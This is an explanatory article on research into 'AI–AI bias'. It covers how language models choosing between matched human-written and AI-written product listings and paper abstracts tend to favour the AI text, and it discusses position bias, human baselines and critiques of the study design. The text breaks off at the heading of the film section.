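# Language models choosing between AI-written and human-written descriptions

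## How the choice experiments work

AI–AI bias is the tendency of large language models, the kind of AI system behind chatbots such as ChatGPT, to choose an item described by a language model over the same item described by a person, and to do so more often than people do. Laurito, Davis and colleagues (2025), in *AI–AI bias*, measured it in three experiments, in which models chose between two products, two scientific papers or two films. They were concerned about a market in which buyers and institutions let AI assistants sort the offers they receive. If the assistants favor model-written pitches, people who write their own lose out or have to pay for a model to write for them.

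The same group posted a preprint, *AI AI Bias* (2024), in July 2024, and the journal PNAS published the final paper in July 2025. In September 2025 PNAS printed a critical letter, Yu's *Addressing the broader implications of AI–AI bias in decision-making systems* (2025), and the group's answer, *Reply to Yu et al* by Kulveit, Laurito and colleagues (2025).

### A single trial

Suppose a seller on an e-commerce site has written a listing for a desk lamp. OpenAI's GPT-4 reduces it to a list of features, without the sales talk. A language model then writes its own listing from this list and the product's title, without seeing the seller's text. In each trial, both listings go into one prompt, and a model has to recommend one of them to a client. The prompt requires a single choice even if the product is, in the preprint's wording, "more or less functionally identical in all of the options".

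A *matched pair* is one item described twice, once by a person and once by a model called the *generator*. The *selector*, which can be a model or a person, chooses between the two. The *AI-choice share* is the fraction of valid choices, over many trials, that go to the item with the AI-written description. A share of 0.5 means no overall preference. A *share point* is a difference of 0.01 between shares, so a move from 0.60 to 0.65 is five share points.

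In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues emphasize that they ask the model to recommend a lamp, not to judge which listing reads better. Both listings describe the same lamp, so a model that keeps recommending the one with the AI-written listing is in effect treating the prose as evidence about the lamp.

### Where the design comes from

Economists developed this kind of test to detect discrimination in hiring. Laurito and colleagues follow the example of *Evidence of ethnic discrimination in the Swedish labor market using experimental data* (Carlsson and Rooth, 2007). Carlsson and Rooth sent fictitious applications showing identical skills to real job openings, and randomly gave each application a Swedish-sounding or a Middle Eastern-sounding name.

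Carlsson and Rooth's 2006 discussion paper of the same title describes the invented applicants as men of 25 to 30 with two to four years of experience in the occupation. The two economists sent 3,228 applications to 1,614 openings, two to each, one with a Swedish first name such as Erik or Lars and the other with an Arabic one such as Ali or Reza. At 527 openings the employer invited at least one of the two men: both in 240 cases, only the one with the Swedish name in 221, and only the one with the Arabic name in 66. The usual summary figure, net discrimination, is the larger one-sided count minus the smaller, divided by the number of usable tests, here (221 − 66) / 527, or about 29%. Applicants with Swedish names received fifty percent more callbacks than those with Arabic names.

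Only the name differs systematically between the two applications, so if employers treat the two groups differently, the name must be the reason.

Laurito and colleagues kept the matched pair and the forced decision but removed the label. The prompts don't identify who wrote each description, so every selector makes a *blind choice*, with only the style of the text as a clue to authorship. The researchers don't assume that a selector recognises AI prose as AI-written, nor do they test for it. Removing the label brings the experiment closer to a real marketplace, where listings rarely carry a note about their author.

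This design also gives experimenters less control. Carlsson and Rooth could change the name and leave the rest of the application alone, but a model-written listing differs from the seller's in word choice, tone, the order of the facts and often length. Any of these differences could affect the selector's choice. Yu argues in the letter that, without explicit labels, the preference may come from surface regularities of style that current models favour, without the models recognising an AI author. Kulveit and colleagues largely accept that description. They call the "identity" framing a useful way to understand the design, and say that a model reacting to AI style would still be treating style as evidence of quality and would hurt human writers just as much. They seem right about the harm, but the style explanation means that the comparison with ethnic discrimination applies more to the form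 of the experiment than to the cause of the result.

### The shared procedure

Five models took part in the final paper, and each served both as generator and as selector:

- GPT-3.5 (OpenAI), in two versions: the paper experiment used GPT-3.5-turbo-1106, which at the time could take in longer texts, and the other two experiments used GPT-3.5-turbo-0125
- GPT-4 (OpenAI), in the version GPT-4-1106-preview
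- Llama 3.1 70B (Meta)
- Mixtral 8x22B (Mistral)
- Qwen2.5 72B (Alibaba)

All the models date from 2023 and 2024, and the findings are about these models. The preprint had a narrower design, in which only GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 wrote texts, several open models served only as selectors, and there was no film experiment.

The experiments combine each of five generators with each of five selectors, giving 25 combinations, or cells, for each of the three kinds of item and 75 in all. In *A Shared Taste for Model-Written Text*, Żatuchin (2026) rebuilt every cell from the counts in the authors' public code repository and found 21,828 valid trials and 1,280 invalid ones. In the final design, each item has one AI-written description per generator, and each selector sees each pair of AI-written and human-written descriptions twice.

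| Domain | Human-written text | Items | Trials per cell | What the selector has to pick |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Products | Listings from an e-commerce site | 109 | 218 or 220 | A product to recommend to a client |
| Papers | The papers' own abstracts | 100, of which 93 appear in the runs | 186 | A paper to include in a literature review |
| Films | Plot summaries from Wikipedia | 250 | 500 | A film to recommend for purchase |

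The one exception is the published value for GPT-4's abstracts with GPT-3.5 as selector, which comes from an older run (January 2024) with four AI-written abstracts per paper.

These trial counts are modest. If we treat the trials as independent, chance alone typically moves a share by three or four percentage points with 186 or 220 trials, and by about two with 500. A share of 0.53 in a single product cell is therefore weak evidence of a preference.

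Each comparison takes two queries. In the first, the prompt gives each of the two texts a temporary number, and the selector answers in free text, as an assistant would answer a user. The second query contains that answer and requests the number of the chosen text, if any, in a fixed format that a program can read. It leaves out the descriptions, so the choice can only come from the first answer.

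If the answer contains no clear choice, the trial counts as an *invalid answer* and is excluded from the share. Laurito and colleagues recorded these failures instead of repeating the query until they got a usable answer. They tolerated invalid rates of up to roughly 30%, and took a rate above about half as a sign that the prompt needed work. In the preprint, they left out three small models that gave over 80% invalid answers, and a fourth that chose the first option in 89% of pairs.

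Invalid answers make up between 5% and 6% of trials in the whole dataset, which is too few to matter much overall, but they are very unevenly spread. Żatuchin counts between 108 and 142 invalid trials out of 500 in each of the five film cells where GPT-3.5 was the selector, so the shares for those cells describe only about three quarters of the trials. If GPT-3.5 avoided choosing more often on some kinds of pairs than on others, those shares would be off by an unknown amount.

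The researchers tried several prompts for writing the descriptions, but they used only one selection prompt per domain and left the effect of other wordings to future research. An AI-choice share therefore depends on both the model and the particular question it was asked.

### Position bias

Many language models have a *position bias*, a tendency to choose the first or the second option regardless of its content. If the human-written listing always came first, a bias toward the first option would look like a preference for human writing. Laurito and colleagues therefore ran every pair in both orders, so a selector that always takes the first option chooses the AI-written text in exactly half of its trials and scores 0.5.

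Showing both orders stops the habit from favouring one side, but the habit can still hide a preference. Laurito and colleagues illustrate this with a selector that takes the first option 80% of the time and, in the remaining 20% of cases, picks the AI-written text nine times out of ten. The trials that go by habit split evenly between the two kinds of text, because each kind comes first equally often. The measured share is then

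0.8 × 0.5 + 0.2 × 0.9 = 0.40 + 0.18 = 0.58.

Anyone who saw only the 0.58 would conclude that the selector barely leans at all.

The same sum works for any selector of this type. Let *h* be the fraction of trials that go by habit and *t* the AI-choice share in the rest. The measured share *S* is

*S* = 0.5*h* + (1 − *h*)*t*,

which rearranges to *S* − 0.5 = (1 − *h*)(*t* − 0.5). Habit shrinks the distance from 0.5 by the factor 1 − *h*. In the example a distance of 0.40 becomes 0.08. Without the swap the error would be far worse: the same selector would score 0.98 if the AI-written text always came first and 0.18 if it always came second, and 0.58 is the average of the two.

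The first-option rate recorded in a table overstates how often a selector picks the first option out of habit, because it also includes choices made on content that happen to fall on the first option. The selector in the example would have a recorded rate of 90%, because half of its choices on content also fall on the first option.

Two selectors with different position habits are therefore hard to compare. When content decides the choice, a selector with a share of 0.58 may favor AI-written text more strongly than one with a share of 0.70. Żatuchin examined the runs for which the repository records positions and found that position habits are large in some cells, and that some selectors prefer the first option while others prefer the second.

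Laurito and colleagues write that the "true bias" in their example could be as high as 90%. Whether that is the right name depends on why the selector falls back on position. *Fragile Preferences* (2025), a study of order effects in language models, distinguishes between using position to break a tie when the selector has no clear preference and letting position distort a preference it does have. If the selector in the example is only breaking ties, it is indifferent on most trials, 0.9 holds only for the minority where it has a preference, and 0.58 is a fair summary of all trials. If position overrides real preferences, 0.9 is closer to the true bias. In both cases, 0.58 is the relevant figure for a seller who wants to know how many sales an AI-written listing would gain in a shop that shuffles its results.

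### From a tilt to a bias

A share above 0.5 does not by itself show bias, since the AI-written description might be better. Yu raises this possibility too, arguing that developers optimise models for fluent and concise text and that a human description with the same substance may seem less polished. Kulveit and colleagues reply that experts wrote much of the human text in the experiments. E-commerce sellers often hire professionals to write their listings, and researchers put considerable effort into their abstracts. This makes a large gap in quality less likely but does not rule it out.

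The main safeguard is a comparison with people. Laurito and colleagues showed human judges some of the same matched pairs, also without saying who wrote what. The judges' AI-choice share is the *human baseline*. The *human–model gap* is the models' AI-choice share minus this baseline, and AI–AI bias is the authors' name for a gap above zero. If models choose the AI-written description in 80% of trials and people do so in 75%, the gap is five share points, and most of the tilt is something that people share. If people do so in only 35%, the gap is 45 points. (The tables in the PNAS paper print a ratio of the two shares, but both its discussion and the later reply define the bias by the difference.)

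Laurito and colleagues treat the human baseline as a plausible upper limit on real quality signals, assuming that if AI prose carried valid information about a product, people would respond to it too. They concede in the preprint that models may be "superhuman" shoppers who pick up on things people miss, but they think a bias particular to models is more likely. Yu similarly objects that models learn to imitate effective communication, so their preferences might reflect efficiency. Kulveit and colleagues reply that the gap shows that the models' choices are misaligned with people's, at least if human judges are the standard. That standard is reasonable for a shopping assistant, which chooses on a person's behalf.

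When people dislike AI-written text, the definition can count a selector as biased even if it has no preference. If the human baseline is 0.30, a selector with no preference scores 0.50, as does one that always takes the first option, so both show a gap of 20 share points. Position bias can therefore produce part of the gap in this situation, although it hides a preference when one looks at the share alone. A large gap is more convincing when the models' own share is also well above 0.5. The gap is also only as reliable as the human baseline, which in these experiments comes from 13 research assistants, six for each domain.

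## Product descriptions: the largest tilt

Language models favored AI-written text most strongly when they chose between products. Laurito and colleagues found that five models from 2023 and 2024 recommended the product with GPT-4's listing in 89% of valid trials on average, and the product with GPT-3.5's listing in 66%. The same five models also judged listings by Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5. Across all 25 pairings of a model that wrote listings with a model that chose between them, the AI-written listing was chosen about 78% of the time, calculated from the averages that Żatuchin reports.

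An assistant that chose like the average selector would send about eight buyers to a seller with a GPT-4 listing for every buyer it sent to one with a human-written listing. With a GPT-3.5 listing, the ratio would be about two to one.

### Matching the content

Laurito and colleagues had GPT-4 list the key details from each seller's listing, and a model then wrote the new description from that list. A model rewriting the listing directly could have kept much of its phrasing, and one given only the title would have had to invent the features. The list is in JSON, a plain format of labelled fields, and for a desk lamp it might give the colour, height, bulb type and number of brightness levels. In a prompt printed in the preprint for use with such a list, the researchers ask for an "advertising description" that is attractive to buyers.

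Every generator received the same list, so GPT-4's lead over GPT-3.5 cannot come from better information about the products. But only GPT-4 wrote from its own notes, which may have helped it a little.

The facts in the seller's listing and the AI-written one match less closely. GPT-4 selected the key details. If it dropped a guarantee or a useful measurement, the AI-written listing was weaker, and the experiment would understate the tilt. If it dropped a drawback that the seller had mentioned in passing, the AI-written listing made the product look better than it was. Generators can also add claims. Given the word "LED" in a list of details, for example, a generator may add a sentence about low electricity bills. Laurito and colleagues call the two texts content-equivalent, but their article doesn't describe checking the facts in each listing. They leave a statistical comparison of the two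 writing styles to future work.

Length may also contribute to the 89%, because neither of the preprint's two product prompts sets a word limit. For the paper abstracts, the same researchers asked for roughly the human length, because the models' abstracts otherwise ran two to three times as long and made the comparison unfair. Liu, Kirshner and Lim (2025), in *Style vs Substance*, found some evidence that length matters for products too. They had GPT rate a sunscreen and a speaker, varying both description length and product quality. Longer descriptions earned higher ratings, and the effect was stronger for the lower-quality products. That experiment covers two products and collected ratings instead of choices between two texts, so it gives no estimate of how much of the 89% might be due to length.

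Sales tone is another possible explanation. *Advertising to Agents* (2026) tested its effect on language models choosing a tool, such as a weather service, from a set of listings. It compared pairs of listings that differed in only one factor, such as a phrase of praise that makes no checkable claim. All five models favored sales copy over a neutral description, and they gave verifiable specifications no more weight than praise. If GPT-4 praised the products more warmly than the sellers did, tone alone could have swayed many choices.

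It is also unclear how skilled the human writers were. In the PNAS article, Laurito and colleagues mention classified ads and writers from an e-commerce site's user base, which suggests ordinary people selling things. But Kulveit and colleagues later replied to Yu that experts typically wrote the listings. A hurried private seller is much easier to outdo than a hired copywriter. Even a professional would have been at some disadvantage, because sellers usually write for a page that also has photographs, a price and a table of specifications, and can leave a good deal out of the text. The selectors saw only the text, and the generators had written theirs from a list of facts, without relying on the rest of a page.

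### What the selector has to decide

The selection prompt introduces the texts as product descriptions from a marketplace and asks what the model recommends choosing. The argument for a bias depends on the model recommending a product, but a model could also take the question to be about the descriptions. In the preprint, Laurito and colleagues at one point describe this step as making the models choose the best descriptions, whereas in the PNAS article the models choose a product to recommend. If a model took the question to be about the descriptions, its vote for GPT-4's listing was a judgment about the writing.

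The prompt also includes a remark that the options may do much the same thing, which comes close to saying that the two products are equivalent. An assistant that treats them as equivalent does its client no harm by choosing based on the prose. The other seller still loses the sale, so the concern about sellers holds under either reading. The claim that the models reason badly about products is weaker, because the prompt gives them so little else to reason about. A version with different prices, or with one lamp slightly better than the other, would show whether good prose can outweigh a real difference.

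### Results for the five models

GPT-4's listings won between 77% and 95% of valid trials, depending on the selector, and GPT-3.5's between 55% and 76%, according to Żatuchin's count. The two ranges do not overlap. Even the selector that chose GPT-4's text least often chose it more than any selector chose GPT-3.5's. (People picked the two models' listings only 36% and 29% of the time.)

Laurito and colleagues write that the selectors favored listings by GPT-3.5 and Mixtral "only slightly" on average. For GPT-3.5, the average was a two-to-one majority, which looks slight only compared with GPT-4's result. "Only slightly" is accurate for the lowest share in GPT-3.5's range, 0.55. With about 220 trials, a share has to reach roughly 0.57 before chance becomes an unlikely explanation, so 0.55 is compatible with no preference.

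The win rates for the other generators can be partly worked out from Żatuchin's re-analysis. Llama 3.1's listings won about 83% of trials when the other four models chose, but only 63% when Llama itself chose, which averages to about 79%. Since the overall average is 78%, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 must together average about 78% as well. If Mixtral's text did about as well as GPT-3.5's, as the article's wording suggests, Qwen2.5's win rate was in the high eighties, close to GPT-4's.

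Position bias affects how to read the low cells because it caps the AI-choice share. If a selector takes the first option in a fraction *r* of its trials, where *r* is at least one half, its AI-choice share cannot exceed 1.5 − *r*. The AI-written text comes first in half the trials, so wins from that position contribute at most 0.5. Its other wins must come from trials where the selector takes the second option, which make up 1 − *r* of the total.

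Llama 3.1 chose the first option in 73% of its 220 trials with GPT-4's listings, so the share of trials in which it chose GPT-4's text could not exceed 0.77. The lowest share for any selector was also 0.77, so that figure almost certainly belongs to Llama. If the position table and the published share describe the same run, Llama chose GPT-4's listing all 110 times it came first and 59 of the 110 times it came second. The human seller's listing won the other 51 trials, all when it came first, which suggests a stronger preference for GPT-4's text than the 0.77 share does alone.

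The same limit explains part of Mixtral's poor result as a generator. With Mixtral's listings, Llama chose the first option in 92% of trials, so it could not have chosen those listings more than about 58% of the time, however strongly it preferred them.

GPT-3.5 gave no clear choice in 44 of its 220 trials with GPT-4's listings, far more than any other selector. Even if it had chosen the seller's listing in all 44, it would still have chosen GPT-4's in more than 60% of the 220 trials.

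Laurito and colleagues report a combined *p*-value below 10⁻¹⁶ for the whole product experiment. They used Fisher's method, which merges the *p*-values of separate tests into a single test of the hypothesis that no preference exists in any of them. The method assumes independent tests, but these 25 all reuse the same 109 human-written listings, so the exact figure means little. Chance is still a very unlikely explanation, because the average of 0.89 lies about eight standard errors from 0.5 even if we count each product only once. A more practical concern is that the 109 products came from one site and that the researchers, as they mention in the preprint, selected them by hand. Human-written listings from another shop might do better or worse against AI-written ones.

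### A plainer request to the generator

In early trials, Laurito and colleagues noticed that their AI-written listings sounded overstated next to the sellers'. For the preprint they therefore added a second generation prompt, which asked for a product listing based on the JSON summary but dropped the request to make it attractive. It also left out the product's title, so that the generator could not pick up the style of a human-written title.

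Eight selectors compared each text from the two prompts with the seller's listing. Six were open models from the Llama 3, Mixtral and Qwen1.5 families. The table orders the selectors by how often they chose GPT-4's text under the advertising prompt.

| Selector | GPT-4's text, advertising prompt | GPT-4's text, plain prompt | GPT-3.5's text, advertising prompt | GPT-3.5's text, plain prompt |
|---|---|---|---|---|
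| Mixtral 8x22B | 0.95 | 0.96 | 0.79 | 0.69 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.74 | 0.70 |
| Llama-3-70B | 0.89 | 0.79 | 0.64 | 0.59 |
| GPT-4 | 0.88 | 0.87 | 0.62 | 0.55 |
| Llama-3-8B | 0.84 | 0.86 | 0.70 | 0.64 |
| Qwen1.5-14B | 0.84 | 0.82 | 0.67 | 0.59 |
| Qwen1.5-72B | 0.83 | 0.86 | 0.64 | 0.60 |
| Qwen1.5-4B | 0.53 | 0.56 | 0.52 | 0.52 |
| Average | 0.83 | 0.83 | 0.67 | 0.61 |

Laurito and colleagues conclude that the models prefer AI-written listings regardless of the prompt used to generate them. For listings written by GPT-4, switching from the advertising prompt to the plain one made almost no difference. GPT-4 chose its own listings in 88% of trials with the advertising prompt and 87% with the plain one, and Llama-3-70B was the only model whose rate of choosing GPT-4's listings changed by more than three percentage points.

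The share for GPT-3.5's text fell with seven of the eight selectors and stayed level with the other. The average dropped by five to six points. It had been 16 or 17 points above an even split, so about a third of the tilt disappeared. Either the request to sound attractive or the sight of the seller's title had therefore been helping GPT-3.5, but both changed at once, so the comparison cannot separate their effects.

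GPT-4's listings did no worse without the instruction, which is harder to interpret. They may win for reasons unrelated to salesmanship, or GPT-4 may write sales copy whenever someone asks it for a product listing, even without the instruction. The preprint includes no measure of how promotional the texts were under either prompt, but the result in *Advertising to Agents* gives some reason to take the second possibility seriously. A stricter check would have a model remove the praise from both listings and then repeat the choice.

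### The ability of the selector and of the generator

In the preprint's table, more capable models seem at first to lean more toward AI-written descriptions. Qwen1.5-4B barely leaned, choosing them in 52% to 56% of trials. It has four billion parameters, the adjustable numbers inside a model, and parameter count is a rough guide to ability. Mixtral 8x22B, which is many times larger, chose GPT-4's listings in 95% to 96% of trials.

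Between these extremes, the pattern does not hold. Llama-3-8B is twice the size of Qwen1.5-4B, yet it chose GPT-4's text about 85% of the time, about as often as Llama-3-70B. Within the Qwen1.5 family, that share jumps between 4 billion and 14 billion parameters and then stays flat up to 72 billion. GPT-3.5 chose GPT-4's listings as often as GPT-4 did, and it chose GPT-3.5's listings more often than GPT-4 did.

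The evidence for a link between selector size and tilt therefore rests on one model, which may not have been comparing the listings very well. Qwen1.5-4B took the first option in 68% of the 880 product trials for which the preprint gives a position rate. Its share could still have been as high as 0.82 with that habit, so the habit alone cannot explain a result near 0.5. Many of its choices were probably close to random, which would also produce a share near 0.5. The other evidence from small models would have come from three that gave mostly invalid answers and one that nearly always took the first option, but the researchers had to exclude all four. A selector probably needs some minimum skill before it can show any preference between two texts. Above that minimum, these data show no sign that more able selectors have a stronger tilt.

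More able selectors separate GPT-4's text from GPT-3.5's more sharply. Averaged over both prompts, GPT-4 as selector gave GPT-4's text 29 share points more than GPT-3.5's, while GPT-3.5 gave it 17 or 18 points more. This gap was 18 points for the smaller Llama and 22 or 23 for the larger. Across the three Qwen models, it rose from 2 or 3 points to 20, then to 22 or 23. The increases among the larger models are small enough to be noise, but the gap widens with ability in all three families.

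The clear gap between GPT-4's listings and GPT-3.5's fits better with stronger selectors responding to some property that GPT-4's listings have more of than with a preference for any AI-sounding text, which would not obviously produce such a gap. That property may or may not be a kind of quality that matters to buyers. The human judges' rates for the two generators, 36% and 29%, were much closer together than the models' rates.

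The evidence about generators is more consistent. In the preprint, GPT-4's text beat GPT-3.5's in all 16 comparisons, which covered every selector and both prompts, although the margin was only one to four points with Qwen1.5-4B. In the final experiment, GPT-3.5 and Mixtral, the two weakest generators by the general benchmarks of the time, also wrote the listings that won by the smallest margins. Yet in the preprint Mixtral chose GPT-4's text more often than any other selector did, so a model can strongly favor AI-written listings even if the ones it writes are unremarkable.

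Five generators are too few to establish a trend. They also differ in age, training and house style, and a benchmark of general knowledge or reasoning is a poor measure of skill at writing advertisements. Still, if ability affects the tilt at all, these results suggest that the ability of the model writing the listing matters most.

### Newer models

This affects how the results carry over to current systems, which are far more capable than GPT-4 was in 2023. Better generators might widen the tilt, though GPT-4's listings already won 95% of trials with one selector, which leaves little room for an increase. Better selectors might instead focus on the features rather than the prose and come closer to an even split, since the two listings largely share the same features. The data cover models from 2023 and 2024 and don't establish either outcome, and Żatuchin expressly limits the re-analysis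 to the five models in the experiment.

No published study appears to have rerun the 109-product test on models from 2025 or 2026. The closest experiment is in *What Is Your AI Agent Buying?* (2025), where Claude Sonnet 4, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash bought from a simulated shop after another model had revised one of eight listings. The revising model had data on how often the buyer had chosen each product and wrote to persuade that buyer, whereas the generators in the 109-product test wrote for buyers in general.

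A rerun would still need to show each pair in both orders. In the tool experiments of *Advertising to Agents*, listing a tool first raised its share of selections by about 72 percentage points when the two descriptions were identical, although Claude favored the tool listed second. A position effect that large could hide most of a preference for either description.

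## Paper abstracts: a smaller tilt

The same five models from 2023 and 2024 also favored AI-written text when they chose between scientific papers, but less strongly than with products. Laurito and colleagues report that GPT-3.5, GPT-4, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 picked the paper with GPT-4's abstract over the one with the authors' own abstract in 78% of valid trials on average. With GPT-3.5's abstracts, the figure was 60%. For product listings, the figures were 89% with GPT-4's text and 66% with GPT-3.5's.

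### Writing the abstracts

The researchers drew 100 papers at random from ScisummNet, a collection that Yasunaga and colleagues published in 2019 for research on summarising scientific papers. Because the collection predates ChatGPT, none of the human-written abstracts can have been written with its help.

The runs include only 93 of the 100 papers, but the missing seven could not change the result much. The average share for GPT-4's abstracts is 0.78. It would be 0.73 if they had lost every trial on the missing papers and 0.80 if they had won every trial.

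Each generator received the full text of a paper, minus the abstract, and a short instruction to read the paper and write an abstract. The product experiment supplied a list of features, but here each generator had to find the main points of a long document, so the result depends on its reading comprehension as well as its writing. The instruction also contained no request to make the text attractive.

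The prompt limited the AI-written abstract to roughly the length of the human one, because the models' first attempts had run two to three times as long. A 500-word abstract can include details of the data, method and results that a 200-word one has to leave out, so a selector that is given only the abstracts has good reason to prefer the longer one, whoever wrote it.

Laurito and colleagues write that the models did not keep exactly to the requested number of words, but that the two sets of abstracts ended up at about the same length. The AI-written abstracts could still have been, say, 10% longer, and that extra length could have won them some trials. Abstracts of equal length can also differ in content, because one writer may devote 200 words to background and another to results.

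### Choosing a paper

The selection prompt, which the preprint prints in full, presents two abstracts from papers "relevant to a specific research field". The selector must choose the one paper that would be more appropriate for a literature review, based on the content of the abstracts. The prompt doesn't name the field or the topic of the review, so the selector has nothing to match the abstracts against. Because both abstracts describe the same paper, neither choice makes the review better or worse.

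The prompt is ambiguous in the same way as the product prompt, because it includes a question about papers but ends with an instruction to pick one of the abstracts.

### Results by generator

The averages of 78% and 60% cover only the two OpenAI generators. Based on the averages in Żatuchin's re-analysis, selectors chose the AI-written abstract about 61% of the time across all 25 combinations of generator and selector. For the other three generators, Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5, the average works out to about 56%.

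| Generator | Product listings | Paper abstracts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 | 0.89 | 0.78 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.66 | 0.60 |
| Llama 3.1, Mixtral and Qwen2.5 (average) | 0.78 | 0.56 |
| All five | 0.78 | 0.61 |

Most of the drop from products to papers therefore comes from the three open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. Their texts lost about 22 share points, compared with 11 for GPT-4's and six for GPT-3.5's. As a group, they beat GPT-3.5 easily at writing listings but fell slightly behind it at writing abstracts. Perhaps they handled a whole paper as input less well, or followed the word limit less closely, but it isn't possible to tell which from the published shares.

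All five selectors usually chose GPT-4's abstracts over the human-written ones. GPT-3.5 chose them in 69% of trials, and a rerun of that test in January 2025 gave 71%. The other four selectors must have averaged about 80%. Selectors did not choose abstracts more often when their own model had written them.

Laurito and colleagues shade the cells of their results matrix where chance could explain the preference (*p* above 0.05). With 186 trials, a share has to reach about 0.57 for its cell to be unshaded. The average for the three open-weight generators is lower than that, so many of their 15 cells are probably not significant. Żatuchin also reports that the averages of the best and worst generators in a domain differ by at most 26 percentage points. The weakest of the three on papers must therefore have averaged between about 0.52 and 0.56, which is close to no preference.

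Laurito and colleagues give a combined *p*-value of 0.001 for the whole paper experiment, compared with less than 10⁻¹⁶ for products. A value of 0.001 seems too large for the shares they publish. Even if we count each of the 93 papers only once, an average of 0.78 is more than five standard errors from 0.5, and GPT-4's abstracts alone should make the combined *p*-value far smaller than 0.001. The correction for multiple tests that they mention would not explain the difference. The combined value is still compatible with a strong preference for GPT-4's abstracts and hardly any for the weakest generator's, which is roughly what the averages show.

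### Why the tilt is smaller

Position bias does not explain the smaller tilt. When GPT-4 wrote the abstracts, the selectors chose the first option between 40% (Qwen2.5) and 58% (Llama 3.1) of the time, whereas Llama had chosen the first product listing in 73% of trials. According to Żatuchin, the order of the texts decided the outcome for about a quarter of the papers with GPT-4's abstracts, compared with a median of 40% across all runs with recorded positions. Position bias therefore hides less of the preference for abstracts than for products, and removing it from both experiments would probably widen the difference between them.

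The preprint offers a closer comparison because it includes product listings from a prompt that, like the one for abstracts, did not ask for attractive text. In this older version of the paper experiment, seven of eight selectors chose GPT-4's abstracts in 70% to 82% of trials, while the small Qwen1.5-4B chose them in 52%. On average, the eight selectors chose GPT-4's abstracts 73% of the time and its listings from that prompt 83% of the time. For GPT-3.5, the averages were 58% and 61%.

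Without the sales instruction, GPT-3.5 has almost the same modest advantage in both domains, while GPT-4 still does about ten points better with listings. The word limit on abstracts may account for some of that gap, since the listings had no limit. The human-written abstracts were probably also stronger competition if, as Kulveit and colleagues argue, researchers take great care over their abstracts, which have to stand on their own. Scientific abstracts also follow fixed conventions, which leave less room for a model's style to stand out.

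Familiarity may also have led selectors to favor the human-written abstracts. The papers had been public for years when the companies trained these models, so the training data could have included the original abstracts. Repeating the experiment with a word limit on the listings and with papers newer than the models would test two of these explanations directly.

### Style as evidence about the paper

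In their preprint, Laurito and colleagues interpreted the product result as discrimination but called the result for papers inconclusive. One reason was that their human judges also leaned toward GPT-4's abstracts, so models might be better than researchers at writing them. The other was that an abstract's style can indicate the paper's style. The people who write an abstract usually wrote the paper too, so a reader who finds the abstract clear can expect the paper to be clear, whereas the style of a product description is little evidence of the product's quality.

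The final article considers the three experiments together and finds strong evidence of bias overall. Its definition of bias requires only that the models favor AI-written text more than people do.

The argument from style has some empirical support, at least for papers that people wrote themselves. *LLMs' impact on science*, an article about a large study of preprints, reports that papers written without a language model were more likely to reach peer-reviewed publication if their abstracts used more complex language. The researchers suggest that readers may use the quality of writing as a proxy for the quality of the research. Papers written with a model's help generally used more complex language, but the positive link did not hold for them. The American Institute of Chemical Engineers' *LLMs Enable Scientists to Publish Faster, but Quality Is a Question* (2026) says that, as a result,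 reviewers now also have to evaluate weaker papers that look very good from the outside.

This limits the argument considerably, because an abstract's style is evidence about the paper only if the same people wrote both. In the experiment, GPT-4 wrote one abstract and the researchers who wrote the paper wrote the other, so only the human abstract is a sample of the paper's prose. A clear abstract from GPT-4 gives a selector no reason to expect a clear paper.

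The selector had no access to that information. Its inference may have been reasonable given its input, and most of the scientific writing available when these models were trained came from people. But a rule that was reasonable in 2022 becomes less so as more researchers let a model write or polish their abstracts. The rule also gives authors an easy way to make their papers look better than they are. So the argument weakens the charge that the selectors reason badly, but it doesn't make the outcome any fairer to authors who write without a model.

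The argument from style also covers only part of what a literature review needs. A reviewer mainly wants relevant and reliable findings, and clear writing is at best a weak sign of either. If GPT-4's abstracts won because they stated the findings more fully, the preference would be based on content, which the prompt explicitly told the selector to use. That would be a better defence of the selectors, although both abstracts describe the same findings in the same paper.

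Da Silva, Hazra and colleagues (2026), in *Process-Oriented Evaluation of AI-Assisted Scientific Writing*, compared the original abstracts of 45 computer-science papers with AI-generated ones matched for content and quality of information. They combined 25 automatic language measures into five scores. The AI abstracts scored higher for agency (making clear who does what) and sentence structure, but lower for coherence (how one sentence leads to the next). The average differences were about half the standard deviation of the differences within pairs. If those differences follow a normal curve, the AI abstract had better sentence structure in about 70% of pairs and worse coherence in about 68%.

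These results don't support a simple claim that AI-written abstracts are better, and they leave open which features a selector responds to, but they suggest that a tilt of this kind would survive some human editing. In 869 editing sessions, people made about 300 individual edits per abstract on average, and the differences between the two groups remained. Readers also seem to value a model's edits. Those in *LLM or Human?* (2026) preferred abstracts that a model had edited, and the 20 experts in *What Are LLMs Doing to Scientific Communication?* (2026) found model-improved texts more understandable.

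### Selectors that can read the source

One way to test the argument from style is to give the selector the full paper. The selector would no longer need to infer the paper's quality from a sample of prose, so any remaining preference for the AI-written abstract would need another explanation. The preprint's general template for comparison queries has an optional slot for the full paper, but the selection prompt for this experiment relies on the abstracts.

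The closest recent experiment, *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026), let the judges see the source document and got the opposite result. GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5 wrote summaries and then acted as judges. Each judge saw the source with six unlabelled summaries in random order, one by a person and five by the models. It scored them for informativeness, faithfulness to the source, coherence and conciseness, and ranked them overall. The researchers left out each model's verdicts on its own summaries.

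The judges preferred the human summary to each model's in 70% to 95% of comparisons across five datasets, an AI-choice share of 0.05 to 0.30. One dataset, VISTA, pairs 1,859 real paper abstracts with video presentations of the research. The others contain novels, news reports, legal documents, and research papers with news articles about them. The judges consistently rated the human summaries more informative and faithful, while several models matched or slightly exceeded them on coherence and conciseness. This fits the idea that a model relies more on polish when it cannot check the content.

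This result does not establish that newer models have lost the tilt, because the two experiments set different tasks. Liu and colleagues asked for the best summary and gave explicit criteria, while the models in the earlier experiment had to choose a paper, with no criteria beyond the content of the abstracts. On VISTA, the models also had to write from a recorded talk, whereas the human abstracts were written by people who knew the whole project. Familiarity with the published abstracts could have influenced the judges, but the result can be explained without it, since crowd workers ranked the human summaries above the models' nearly as often. Testing whether access to the source makes the difference would require the same 2026 models to choose between the same abstracts with and without the paper.

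## Film plot summaries: the least stable result

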